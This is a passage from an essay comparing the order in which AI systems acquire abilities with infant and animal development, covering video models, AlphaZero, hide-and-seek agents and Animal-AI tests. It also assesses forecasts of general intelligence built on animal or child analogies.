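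A weak model could resemble weak pupils simply because both guess a lot, so a match between small models and young children does not by itself show that models develop as children do. Tan and colleagues measured similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of d ln(d/m) over the possible answers, where d is the share of children who choose an answer and m is the share of the model's attempts that give it. Lower values mean a closer match. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of children choose the right answer and 10 per cent choose each of three wrong ones. A model that guesses at random gets a divergence of 0.45, while a model that is always right gets about 7.4, because the divergence rises sharply when a model never gives answers that some children choose.

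Of the childhood skills in this study, mental rotation is the closest to unsolved, but Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can do it well. The difficulty must therefore lie in how developers build and train multimodal models.

### Learning physics by watching

Developers usually build multimodal models by adding an image-processing component to a language model. Video models that learn by prediction are a better test of Moravec's explanation because they can learn about objects without any text.

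*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Luis Piloto and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model, built at DeepMind. The model kept a separate record of each object in a scene and predicted what would happen next. The researchers adapted looking-time experiments to it, using prediction error as the measure of surprise. After the equivalent of 28 hours of video, its errors were larger for impossible events, such as one object passing through another, than for possible ones. Similar models without separate records for objects did much worse. The researchers had therefore built in some of the knowledge that infants supposedly need.

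Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) did without this help in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested V-JEPA, a Meta model trained on ordinary videos to predict an abstract summary of parts that have been masked out. On IntPhys, a set of paired possible and impossible videos, V-JEPA made larger prediction errors on the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs. A version trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance. The multimodal language models they tested, and a model that predicted the exact pixels, scored close to chance.

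V-JEPA did well on object permanence but much worse on collisions. It also had trouble with gravity and solidity when the answer depended on something shown earlier, such as whether a container had a bottom. So its strengths only partly match those of young infants. Memory again seems to explain at least some of the difference.

These results favour the explanation based on training data over the one based on evolution. V-JEPA had no evolutionary history and could not read a sentence or add two numbers, but it learned a form of object permanence from a modest amount of video. If Moravec's explanation applied to every kind of AI, object permanence should have been especially hard for V-JEPA to learn.

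*IntPhys 2* (Bordes et al., 2025), a harder benchmark, makes the case less clear. It uses more realistic and complicated scenes to test permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. People were almost always right, while most models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. V-JEPA's success on the simpler videos may therefore have depended on how clean the scenes were. Babies have to deal with cluttered rooms, but psychologists do not usually test them in such settings.

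Tan and colleagues cite the V-JEPA work when they argue that better models of human thinking will need better vision components. Combining such a component with a language model would also be a good experiment. If the combined model quickly overtook other models on object permanence but changed little on tool use, the order in which models acquire these abilities would depend on which components developers choose.

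### Which order is reversed?

Moravec's claim was about calendar time, and by that measure the order of AI capabilities is better described as mixed than as reversed. Computers proved theorems in logic in 1956 and beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in January 2026 the best multimodal models still had trouble following a line through a tangle. But there are many exceptions to this reversed order. For example, babies of three or four months can tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and neural networks could do this well by the mid-2010s, long before any AI system could write a competent essay.

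As models get larger, they may acquire some abilities in the reverse of the childhood order, since most of the early abilities in CoreCognition improved less with size than later ones did. That evidence comes from models that are now old, and Qwen's results show that a new generation of models can improve more on childhood visual tasks than earlier models did from a large increase in size. The order in which abilities emerge with scale could therefore change between generations.

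There is hardly any evidence about the order in which AI systems acquire abilities during training. Tan and colleagues know of no prominent family of multimodal models whose developers have released checkpoints from training. Without these, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a model learns object permanence before or after it learns to name a hammer. A video model would be an easier place to start, because researchers could test it for object permanence, solidity and gravity every few hours of training and compare the order in which it learns them with the order in babies.

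## In what order do AI systems learn when they learn by acting?

An agent that learns by reinforcement in a simulated world can go round a sofa to look for a ball that rolled behind it, which a video model cannot do. The agent starts with random actions and gradually repeats whatever led to rewards. Its own movements change what it sees, objects disappear behind walls, and it can miss a reward if it forgets where they went. These agents are therefore the fairest test of whether AI learns in an animal-like order, and Turner had them in mind when he regretted that most progress was coming from language models.

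The comparison still isn't exact, because an agent starts from random weights, while an animal may start with some knowledge. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised in virtual worlds. In one world, no object ever went behind another. In a second, objects that went out of sight reappeared in the wrong place. When researchers then hid the object a chick had imprinted on, the chick still spent more time near the screen hiding it. If crows and babies start with similar knowledge, an agent that has to learn object permanence from scratch could acquire it at a different point for that reason alone.

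### Ladders in Go

Board games allow a comparison with people who learn the same game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues examined its games at several points in training. After 3 hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. After 72 hours it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

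People learn about ladders, a capturing sequence in Go, very early, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned them only "much later in training". They call this surprising but don't say how many hours into training it happened. A player captures stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to them. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture and the other keeps escaping by a single point, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The escaping player loses the stones at the edge unless they meet a friendly stone on the way.

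The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* suggests that human novices see the repeating pattern in a ladder and extrapolate it, which AlphaGo Zero could not do. Ladders are also hard to learn bit by bit. A beginner can learn to judge whether a group survives by starting with small cases, but someone who reads half a ladder correctly still doesn't know who wins, because the answer may depend on one stone in the far corner. Similarly, knowing one or two of the inputs to the product x₁x₂x₃ doesn't help predict the result.

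The order also depends on the input a system receives. Earlier versions of AlphaGo received information about ladders as part of their input, so they didn't have to discover it. AlphaGo Zero received only the positions of the stones. Its designers could have moved ladders from late in the sequence to the beginning by giving it the same information.

A second network learned by predicting the moves of human experts. It played better at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. So a program can become very strong at Go without following human play closely. The rest of AlphaGo Zero's progress, from capturing stones to judging territory, still looks fairly similar to a human player's.

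### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero used much the same method for chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested its network at many checkpoints. The researchers used a simple formula to try to read human concepts, such as a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity. They also worked out which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning.

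| Training step | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | Material (the value of each side's pieces) starts to predict AlphaZero's estimate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) start to matter |
| About 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle near those in textbooks |

Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first. In a second training run, the concepts appeared at very similar points. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not seen the measurements, compared games between checkpoints and described much the same sequence. He thought the program at step 32,000 differed from the one at 16,000 mainly in its grasp of material, and that the next big improvement was in king safety.

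This is better evidence than the Go timeline because it covers many concepts and more than one run. But almost any learner would probably find material easier than king safety, because pieces are easy to count and judging an attack requires looking several moves ahead. The exact steps also depend on the training settings, and McGrath and colleagues point out that there is no clear accuracy threshold for counting a concept as present.

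Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics (short sequences that win something) before positional play, which pays off much later. To test this, the researchers played checkpoints against each other from ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones. Between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 points on the Elo scale of playing strength in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. If positional skill came later, the quiet openings should have shown the larger gain in the second period, but they didn't. Quiet openings also produced more draws, which makes a difference in strength harder to detect.

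### AlphaZero and the history of chess

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings with those in recorded human games since the fifteenth century. Early players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually tried other first moves. AlphaZero at first chose about equally among all twenty possible first moves, then dropped most of them.

Entropy measures how varied players' first moves are in chess, and it equals log₂ n bits when a player chooses equally among n moves. For humans, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely moves, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to about 3.7. For AlphaZero, it fell during training from 4.32 bits, equivalent to twenty moves, to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs, equivalent to about seven or eight.

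Some of this contrast comes from how the comparison is set up. Any network with random weights starts without strong preferences, while the human records begin with people who already knew how to play. Training also added random variation to AlphaZero's moves. The human sequence comes from many players learning from one another, so it resembles a historical order more than the order in which one person learns.

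AlphaZero's preferred moves also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Two of four runs strongly preferred a pawn move that human players have long favoured. The other two preferred the Berlin defence, a knight move that top players took up much later, after Kramnik championed it. The two replies are about equally good in theory, so chance may decide between them. Image classifiers and small transformers also seemed to stop learning items in the same order from run to run when nothing made one item easier than another.

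### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI had two teams of agents with simulated bodies play hide-and-seek among walls, ramps and boxes. The hiders received a reward of 1 when the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team got a reward for using objects. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

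| Stage | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
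| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still |

All three runs that Baker and colleagues plot follow this sequence. The first four stages also appeared in the same order in a simpler world with one fixed room, and in a version where the hiders also collected food. When the researchers varied the main game, all three versions with random walls produced six stages. Without walls, the game produced four stages with teams of different sizes, but only two when one hider faced one seeker. In some of those games, the hider ran away and carried a box as a shield.

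The stages therefore recur when the environment makes them possible, but the rules make any other order unlikely, because each strategy creates the problem that the next one solves. A seeker has no use for a ramp until there is a shelter to jump into, and a hider gains nothing by locking ramps that no seeker uses. Riding a box depends on an odd rule that lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. Without that rule, stages 5 and 6 would presumably never appear.

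The hiders behaved differently in a game where they had to protect food. They pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

The researchers also gave separate tests to agents from each of the six stages. One test was meant to measure object permanence. An agent watched six boxes slide left or right behind a wall, and the researchers kept its network fixed and trained only a small addition to predict how many boxes had gone each way. Agents from stage 1 did extremely well, but agents from later stages did much worse. Agents got better at returning to a starting point with every stage. Their skill at moving and placing boxes had little relation to the stages, even though the game seemed to center on using objects.

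The order in which skills emerge is hard to interpret if the learner can lose an early one. A researcher who recorded only the agents' first successes might conclude that they acquired object permanence before tool use, much as babies do, while one who tested only the finished agents might conclude that they had learned to use tools without it. Chasing may require an agent to track whatever goes out of sight, and this may become less useful once agents lock things in place, but the experiment doesn't establish why the ability declined.

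The agents also had an advantage over babies. They received the position, speed and size of each visible object instead of images, so they never had to learn to tell where one object ended and another began.

### Animal tests for artificial agents

The Animal-AI Environment compares agents with animals more directly, using tasks adapted from animal experiments. In a simulated arena, an agent has to find food by sight among walls, ramps and boxes. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a nematode worm could solve some of the easiest tasks, while only animals such as corvids and chimpanzees had solved the hardest.

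The environment launched with a competition in which developers could train their agents in the arena but did not see the test tasks in advance. The best early entries scored about 40 per cent, while people scored close to 100. Navigation and choosing between rewards were among the easier tasks for AI, and object permanence and planning were much harder. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) describes the 900 tasks that the organisers released after the competition, in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty.

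*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The agents were significantly worse than the children at detours, object permanence, and working out where food must be by ruling out other places. Both groups did poorly on tool use.

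The researchers tested finished agents, so they measured how difficult the tasks were, not the order in which agents learn them. The order of difficulty looks similar to the order in animals, with navigation first, hidden objects later and tools last. GPT-4o, by contrast, did much better on CoreCognition's questions about tools than on those about object permanence. Choosing the right tool in a picture is a different skill from picking one up and using it, so where tool use falls in the order depends heavily on whether the test requires action.

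### Hidden food and agents without memory

The control tasks in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* were like the hidden-food tasks, except that the food stayed visible. In the cup task, food falls into one of three enclosures. In the chick task, food rolls to one side of the arena, and the lights may go out before it gets there. The table covers some of the agents and gives the percentage of tasks each one passed. Three agents learned with the same method, Dreamer-v3, but trained on different sets of tasks.

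| Agent | Basic tasks | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Chick task, visible | Chick task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 34 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Dreamer-v3, basic tasks only | 80 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer-v3, also visible-food tasks | 18 | 1 | 0 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer-v3, also samples of visible- and hidden-food tasks | 11 | 6 | 7 | 27 | 25 |
| Fixed rules, no memory | 99 | 42 | 11 | 68 | About 48 |

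The last Dreamer-v3 agent did almost as well on the chick task when the food was hidden as when it was visible. That doesn't establish object permanence, because the agent with fixed rules passed about twice as many of the hidden tasks without remembering anything. It only approached food it could see and walked round walls. An agent could also pass many of the hidden tasks by always going behind the largest wall. That strategy doesn't work for the cups, where all three walls are the same width, and no trained agent did well there.

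The children, aged four to seven, passed 74 per cent of the tasks they played. Most of those tasks involved hidden food, compared with fewer than half of the agents' tasks, so the children's overall score understates how well they did relative to the agents.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses the same problem of false passes with a larger set of object-permanence tasks. It uses artificial agents with known abilities to check whether a statistical method can identify an agent's actual abilities. Some of these agents, called "fraudsters", act as though they have object permanence when they don't. A study of the order in which agents acquire capabilities would need a method like this at every checkpoint.

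Turner's argument for a shared order relied on learning by prediction, and the study's two methods differ in whether they learn this way. Dreamer-v3 learns to predict how its world will change, while PPO learns only which actions lead to reward. The best Dreamer-v3 agent passed 20 per cent of all the tasks. The best PPO agent passed 9 per cent, about the same as an agent acting at random. Prediction may have helped, but it did not produce reliable object permanence in this study.

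These failures are weak evidence about what the agents could learn with longer training. They trained for between 2 and 10 million steps, whereas the hide-and-seek agents took 31.7 billion steps to reach stage 4. The drop on basic tasks from 80 per cent to 18 and 11 per cent suggests that the agents forgot simple skills as they trained on other tasks. Children don't normally forget how to fetch a visible toy when they learn to look for a hidden one.

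General-purpose models have also controlled an agent in this arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* tested several multimodal models from 2024 on the Animal-AI tasks without extra training. The models completed some tasks, but children did better. These models had learned mostly from text and images before they acted, so their results don't show the order in which an agent learns from acting.

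### DARPA's infant milestones

In 2018, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the Machine Common Sense programme, which made infant milestones an explicit target. DARPA (2018) argued that developmental psychology offered "a set of targets and a strategy to mimic". One part of the programme aimed to build models that learn about objects, agents and places from experience, as babies do. The milestones range from birth to 18 months, according to TechHQ's *DARPA wants to give AI common sense using child psychology*.

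The tests had three levels, in which a system had to predict what would happen, then learn from experience, then solve problems. Separating prediction from problem-solving was a good idea because babies perform so differently on looking tests and searching tests. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), who helped to evaluate the programme, describe how they applied the concepts and experimental methods of infant research to AI.

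By June 2022, the programme had reported robotic systems that trained only in simulation and learned to grasp objects, adapt to obstacles and change their speed or gait (DARPA, 2022). These results show what particular systems could do, but not the order in which any one system acquired the milestones. Several teams built different systems for the programme, so even a complete list of their successes would not show a developmental order.

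David Moore, one of the programme's evaluators, later discussed it on the podcast Human Centered. The summary of the episode, *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, says that tools built on language models lack a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without words or further training. This judgement concerns an earlier generation of models and a broad ability with no single threshold for success, but it suggests that the programme had not settled how to give machines an infant's common sense.

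### Following one agent through training

None of these experiments recorded when a single agent reached each of a series of infant milestones. McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero closely, but only in chess. Baker and colleagues tested agents from different stages of training, but on five tasks of their own. The Animal-AI studies used tasks from animal research but tested agents only after training. The experiments therefore leave open the most plausible version of the infant-order claim, which concerns agents with something like an infant's experience.

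Researchers could run a better test with existing tools. They could train several copies of an agent from different random starts and give each the Animal-AI tasks, with their controls, at frequent checkpoints. They could then change how often objects disappear from view, or which actions earn a reward. If object permanence moved from early to late in the order of learning, that order would depend mainly on the world and its rewards. If it kept its place across very different worlds, the case for a general developmental order would be much stronger.

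It would also help to separate what a system learns by watching from what it learns by acting, because what it learns by watching may change the order in which it learns the rest. The model in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tracks what each object is and where it is, and uses its own predictions to keep tracking objects that are out of sight. It learned object permanence by observation alone. An agent that started with such a model might have object permanence before it took any action, as the newborn chicks seemed to. An agent without one might learn to navigate first and acquire object permanence later, even though both agents learn by acting.

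## What could a forecaster infer from a fixed order?

Turner hoped a shared order would help forecasters judge how far AI still had to go. But even if the order were well established, forecasters would need further assumptions to base a forecast on it.

Doctors make this kind of inference about children. A baby who has just learned to stand alone will probably walk within a few months, because most babies do. A forecaster would likewise find the last milestone that AI has passed, see which ones remain and estimate how long they will take. This works only if three requirements hold:

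1. The order requirement: the order holds for the system that the forecast is about, not just for babies, crows or small language models.
2. The timing requirement: the time between milestones is predictable.
3. The endpoint requirement: a system that passes the last milestone has general intelligence.

It is doubtful that today's AI meets the order requirement. Language models acquire skills in fairly similar orders during training, but those orders are much less similar to children's. A forecaster also needs to know the order in which skills will appear over calendar time, which depends on what developers choose to build.

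The endpoint requirement is easy to overlook because it is already met for children. A toddler who passes the last object permanence task will go on to learn to read and hold a job, but a chimpanzee who passes it will not. Passing is a good sign of what comes next only in a species whose later development we already know.

### An order contains no dates

Suppose that AI passed the first four of five milestones in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. The order would be the same whether the fifth came in 2026, 2030 or 2070. The reason to expect 2030 is the even spacing of the dates, which a forecaster could extrapolate without knowing anything about children.

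The number of milestones left doesn't measure the remaining distance either, because it depends on who wrote the list. Uzgiris and Hunt divided object permanence into fifteen tasks, while Li and colleagues treated it as one of twelve abilities, so a forecaster could count it as fifteen steps or as one.

Species can pass through the same stages at very different ages, as jays and magpies do. Researchers can give typical ages for a species because they can watch many of its young grow up. Forecasters have only one history of AI to study, and it doesn't yet include the milestone they most want to date.

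### How much one milestone should change a forecast

A milestone can be evidence about when general intelligence will arrive, even if it doesn't give a date. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely AI would be to pass the milestone if general intelligence were near than if it were not.

Say a forecaster gives a 20 per cent probability that general intelligence is near, meaning within ten years. AI then passes a milestone that had a probability of 0.9 if general intelligence is near and 0.3 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

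(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43 per cent

Now suppose that AI can also reach the milestone by another route, such as memorising similar examples or using a method that works only on that task. The milestone then becomes likely even if general intelligence is far off. If 0.3 rises to 0.8, the result is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22 per cent

The same success that more than doubled the first estimate barely changes the second. Chess is a real example. Fast search through possible moves was enough for a program to beat the world champion. Such a program had seemed likely to be able to reason about other things too, because people have to reason to play chess well.

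A forecaster can also go wrong by counting related milestones separately. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that general intelligence is near at 20 per cent, then sees three milestones, each three times as likely if it is near as if it is not. If the milestones are independent, the probability rises to 87 per cent. But if all three were reached because developers added more training text, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the probability should be closer to 43 per cent. A fixed order makes this problem worse. If every system that passes the fifth milestone has already passed the first four, someone who knows a system has passed the fifth learns nothing more from the first four.

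### From lizard robots to human ones

Moravec made one of the most detailed forecasts based on an animal sequence. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each with roughly the computing power of a particular animal's brain. The dates for the second and third generations come from his book *Robot*.

| Animal | MIPS | Expected | What the robot could do |
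|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Almost any simple chore, if someone writes a program for it |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2020 | Learn from success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2030 | Rehearse tasks in simulation before doing them |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec based the figures on the retina, whose function scientists understood fairly well. It checks each of about a million small regions for edges and movement ten times a second. From his own work on robot vision, he knew that each check took at least 100 computer instructions, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied by 75,000 and rounded up to 100 million MIPS.

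This method was meant to satisfy the timing requirement, since computing power had grown fairly steadily for decades. But Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power kept rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the 1970s he had put it at a trillion operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years. He raised the figure to 10 trillion in the 1980s and to 100 trillion in the 1990s, the second time because he had switched from comparing numbers of neurons to comparing volumes of tissue.

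The hardware nevertheless arrived roughly on time. By 2010, a fast desktop processor could run at about 100,000 MIPS, which was enough for his mouse. Some graphics cards for home computers can now do more than 100 trillion simple operations per second. This fits the prediction in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

The robots did not arrive with it. Moravec was right that small robot vacuum cleaners would come first, but a robot that could do almost any simple chore did not exist by 2010 and still does not. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reviewed the field in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter.

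Moravec wrote that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, people would someday find animal or human skills that robots still lacked even with enough power to match the whole brain. That seems to have happened for the lizard and the mouse. Even if his estimate for the lizard were a hundred times too low, the corrected figure would be 500,000 MIPS, well within reach of current hardware. Robots more likely lack the necessary software, training data and bodies, and a chart of computing power is little help in predicting when those will arrive.

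The order is harder to judge. Moravec's sequence was about robots, and it gives no way to place a system that reasons without a body. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately, possibly before monkey-like robots, and to be combined with robots in the fourth generation. The fact that AI systems wrote competent essays before any robot could tidy a kitchen therefore does not show that the sequence failed.

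### Four children of different ages

In 2007, Brooks set out four research goals based on children's abilities, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007). He returned to them at length about a decade later in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*:

| Child's age | Ability | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recognising objects | Knowing that an oddly shaped chair is a chair |
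| 4 | Understanding language | Following a conversation among several people |
| 6 | Using the hands | Tying shoelaces and eating with chopsticks |
| 8 | Understanding people | Knowing that someone else holds a false belief |

Each of Brooks's four goals is from a different domain, and he did not claim that AI would reach them in order of age, so they do not form a ladder. He also rejected the endpoint requirement, since he thought a system with all four abilities would have come only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence.

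Brooks deliberately set no tests for these goals because he thought developers would learn to pass a test without acquiring the broader competence. That worry is reasonable, but without tests nobody can say exactly when AI reaches a goal. AI has clearly advanced further in language than in dexterity. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks acknowledged language models' proficiency but described progress on robot hands with fingers as very slow. If AI does reach all four goals, it will probably match the four-year-old's language before the six-year-old's dexterity, which would follow the order of age. It might well also match some of the eight-year-old's social understanding before the six-year-old's dexterity, which would not follow that order.

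His dated predictions from January 2018 look more like a ladder. He said that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He did not expect any robot before 2050 to understand its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans. All three predictions were still open in mid-2026.

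"No earlier than" dates are also hard to get wrong, because they fail only if the system arrives early, and Brooks has not published a test for the mouse. His prediction about conversation was easier to check. He expected that by 2025 there would be deployed systems that could carry long-term context and did not fall into obvious patterns. He now thinks this was too optimistic, because language models avoid the obvious patterns but do not carry long-term context. Brooks had put an agent that could hold a conversation five years ahead of one that matched a mouse, so he was not assuming that AI would match animals before it acquired human language.

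### Cats before humans

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, claims that the order is necessary. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before the human level, and that it was nowhere near either.

A year later he added an argument based on size. A cat has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in total. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. He argued that if the two are about the same size but the cat understands the physical world much better, AI must be missing something big.

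Language Log objects that a connection between neurons is much more complicated than a parameter. Readers there added that much of a cat's brain controls its body, which a language model doesn't have to do. The first point suggests that the cat's brain is effectively larger than its number of connections implies, and the second that less of it is available for thinking. Together they make the match in size nearly worthless as evidence, though neither shows that LeCun is wrong about what AI lacks.

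LeCun's claim has no date, so it depends on the order requirement but not the timing requirement. If human-level AI must be able to do everything a person can do, including crossing a cluttered room, then it needs many of a cat's abilities by definition. The claim is more interesting if it means that AI cannot learn to do science or run a company without first learning what a cat knows. Nobody has established that, and it would be hard to refute without an agreed test of cat-level intelligence.

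He has since put the idea into practice. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn from sources such as cameras and predict the consequences of actions. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he conceded at a conference in June 2026 that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. A few weeks later, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued that language models would not lead to real intelligence at all. If his company succeeds, its systems would be a good test of whether AI trained on animal-like experience learns in an animal-like order.

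### Comparing brains by computation

Other forecasters compare AI with animals to estimate how much computation general intelligence needs. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 draft report on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later.

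The method needs a way to convert a brain's computation into a model's. As a check, Cotra argued that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor examined this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* by looking at learning a new category of image from a few examples, one of the hardest things bees can do. Shor found that bees and the models of the time were roughly comparable in performance and computation.

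This supports Cotra's conversion, but only for one task, and the bee also uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find food. If the computation that developers can afford doubles every year, a tenfold error in the conversion moves the forecast date by about three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by about ten.

Cotra used animals to measure computation, so her forecast doesn't require AI to pass through a bee stage and then a mouse stage. It could be wrong mainly about timing. Its median date is still well in the future, and that date shifted by ten years in two years, which gives some idea of how uncertain the forecast was.

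Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, relied more directly on a ranking. In 2022 he proposed that the general capability of a well-designed brain or network depends mainly on its total training computation, which is its operations per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. These are some of his estimates:

| Brain or AI system | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
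| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell inferred from the growth of computing that AI should have matched bees between 2012 and 2016 and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and should match humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75 per cent chance of general intelligence by 2032, so it is too early to judge his main forecast.

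It isn't clear how anyone could check the earlier stages. AlphaGo is above the lizard in the table, but it can't catch flies as a lizard can. Cannell accepted that comparing specialised systems directly was mostly meaningless. He suggested that an agent trained to play the video game Minecraft was somewhere between a cat and a raven, but this was a judgement about very different skills. Living species also don't form a single ranking.

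The human estimate also depends heavily on one assumption. Cannell thought the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second but counted these as 10¹⁶, because the brain uses only the connections it needs at each moment while a standard network uses nearly all of them. Without this adjustment, the human total falls to 10²³ operations, which GPT-3 passed in 2020.

Cannell and LeCun both thought that the largest language models had caught up with cats in size or computation, but they drew opposite conclusions. Cannell inferred that AI was already about as capable as some animals, so human-level AI was probably close. LeCun inferred that size is not enough, because AI couldn't do what cats do. They disagree about whether a language model's abilities can make up for the animal abilities it lacks, and counting connections or operations can't settle that.

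### From preschool to high school

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce systems that do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

He based his dates on trends in computing power and the efficiency of training methods, and on improvements that turn a chatbot into something more like a colleague. He expected these together to produce another jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He used school ages only to describe the jump in familiar terms, and he admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect.

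Matching each model to a child's age does not hold up well as a claim about order. GPT-2 was never much like a preschooler, who can find a hidden toy but can't write a paragraph about unicorns. Most of the models in the *Baby Vision* study of January 2026 still scored below the average three-year-old on a small set of visual puzzles, although they were much newer than GPT-4. A single age can describe a child reasonably well because a child's abilities tend to grow together, but a model can be at high school level in one subject and nursery level in another.

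The endpoint is more plausible because Aschenbrenner defined it by a kind of work instead of an age. An AI system could do an AI researcher's job without resembling a person at any earlier age, so the forecast could come true even though the school comparison is poor. The deadline has not yet passed. If he is right, that will be evidence for his trends in computing and training methods, but not evidence that AI systems acquire capabilities in the same order as children.

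### When an early ability is missing

The best argument for these developmental ladders is that they could help identify what AI still lacks. *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, a proposal for modelling the mind, suggests that the abilities of a two- to five-year-old may be a crucial stage on the way to something like an adult. If so, a system that writes legal briefs but can't keep track of a hidden object may have a serious gap. Its later abilities could come partly from text written by people who had the early ones. It might explain how to use a ladder because many people have described it, yet fail in a situation nobody has written about.

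Brooks gives the example of caring for an elderly person, which requires knowing what is the same as yesterday, what has changed and what is likely to change tomorrow. People do this without thinking about it, and he expects even a mouse-level system to have an ongoing existence in which no day simply repeats another. A system that couldn't keep track of these things would be a poor carer, even if it had passed medical exams.

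This argument needs less than a full ladder does. It doesn't require AI to share the whole infant order or to keep to a timetable, only that general intelligence depends on the missing ability. In the earlier example, a milestone had a probability of 0.9 if general intelligence was near and 0.3 if it wasn't. If AI fails to pass it, the estimate falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 3 per cent

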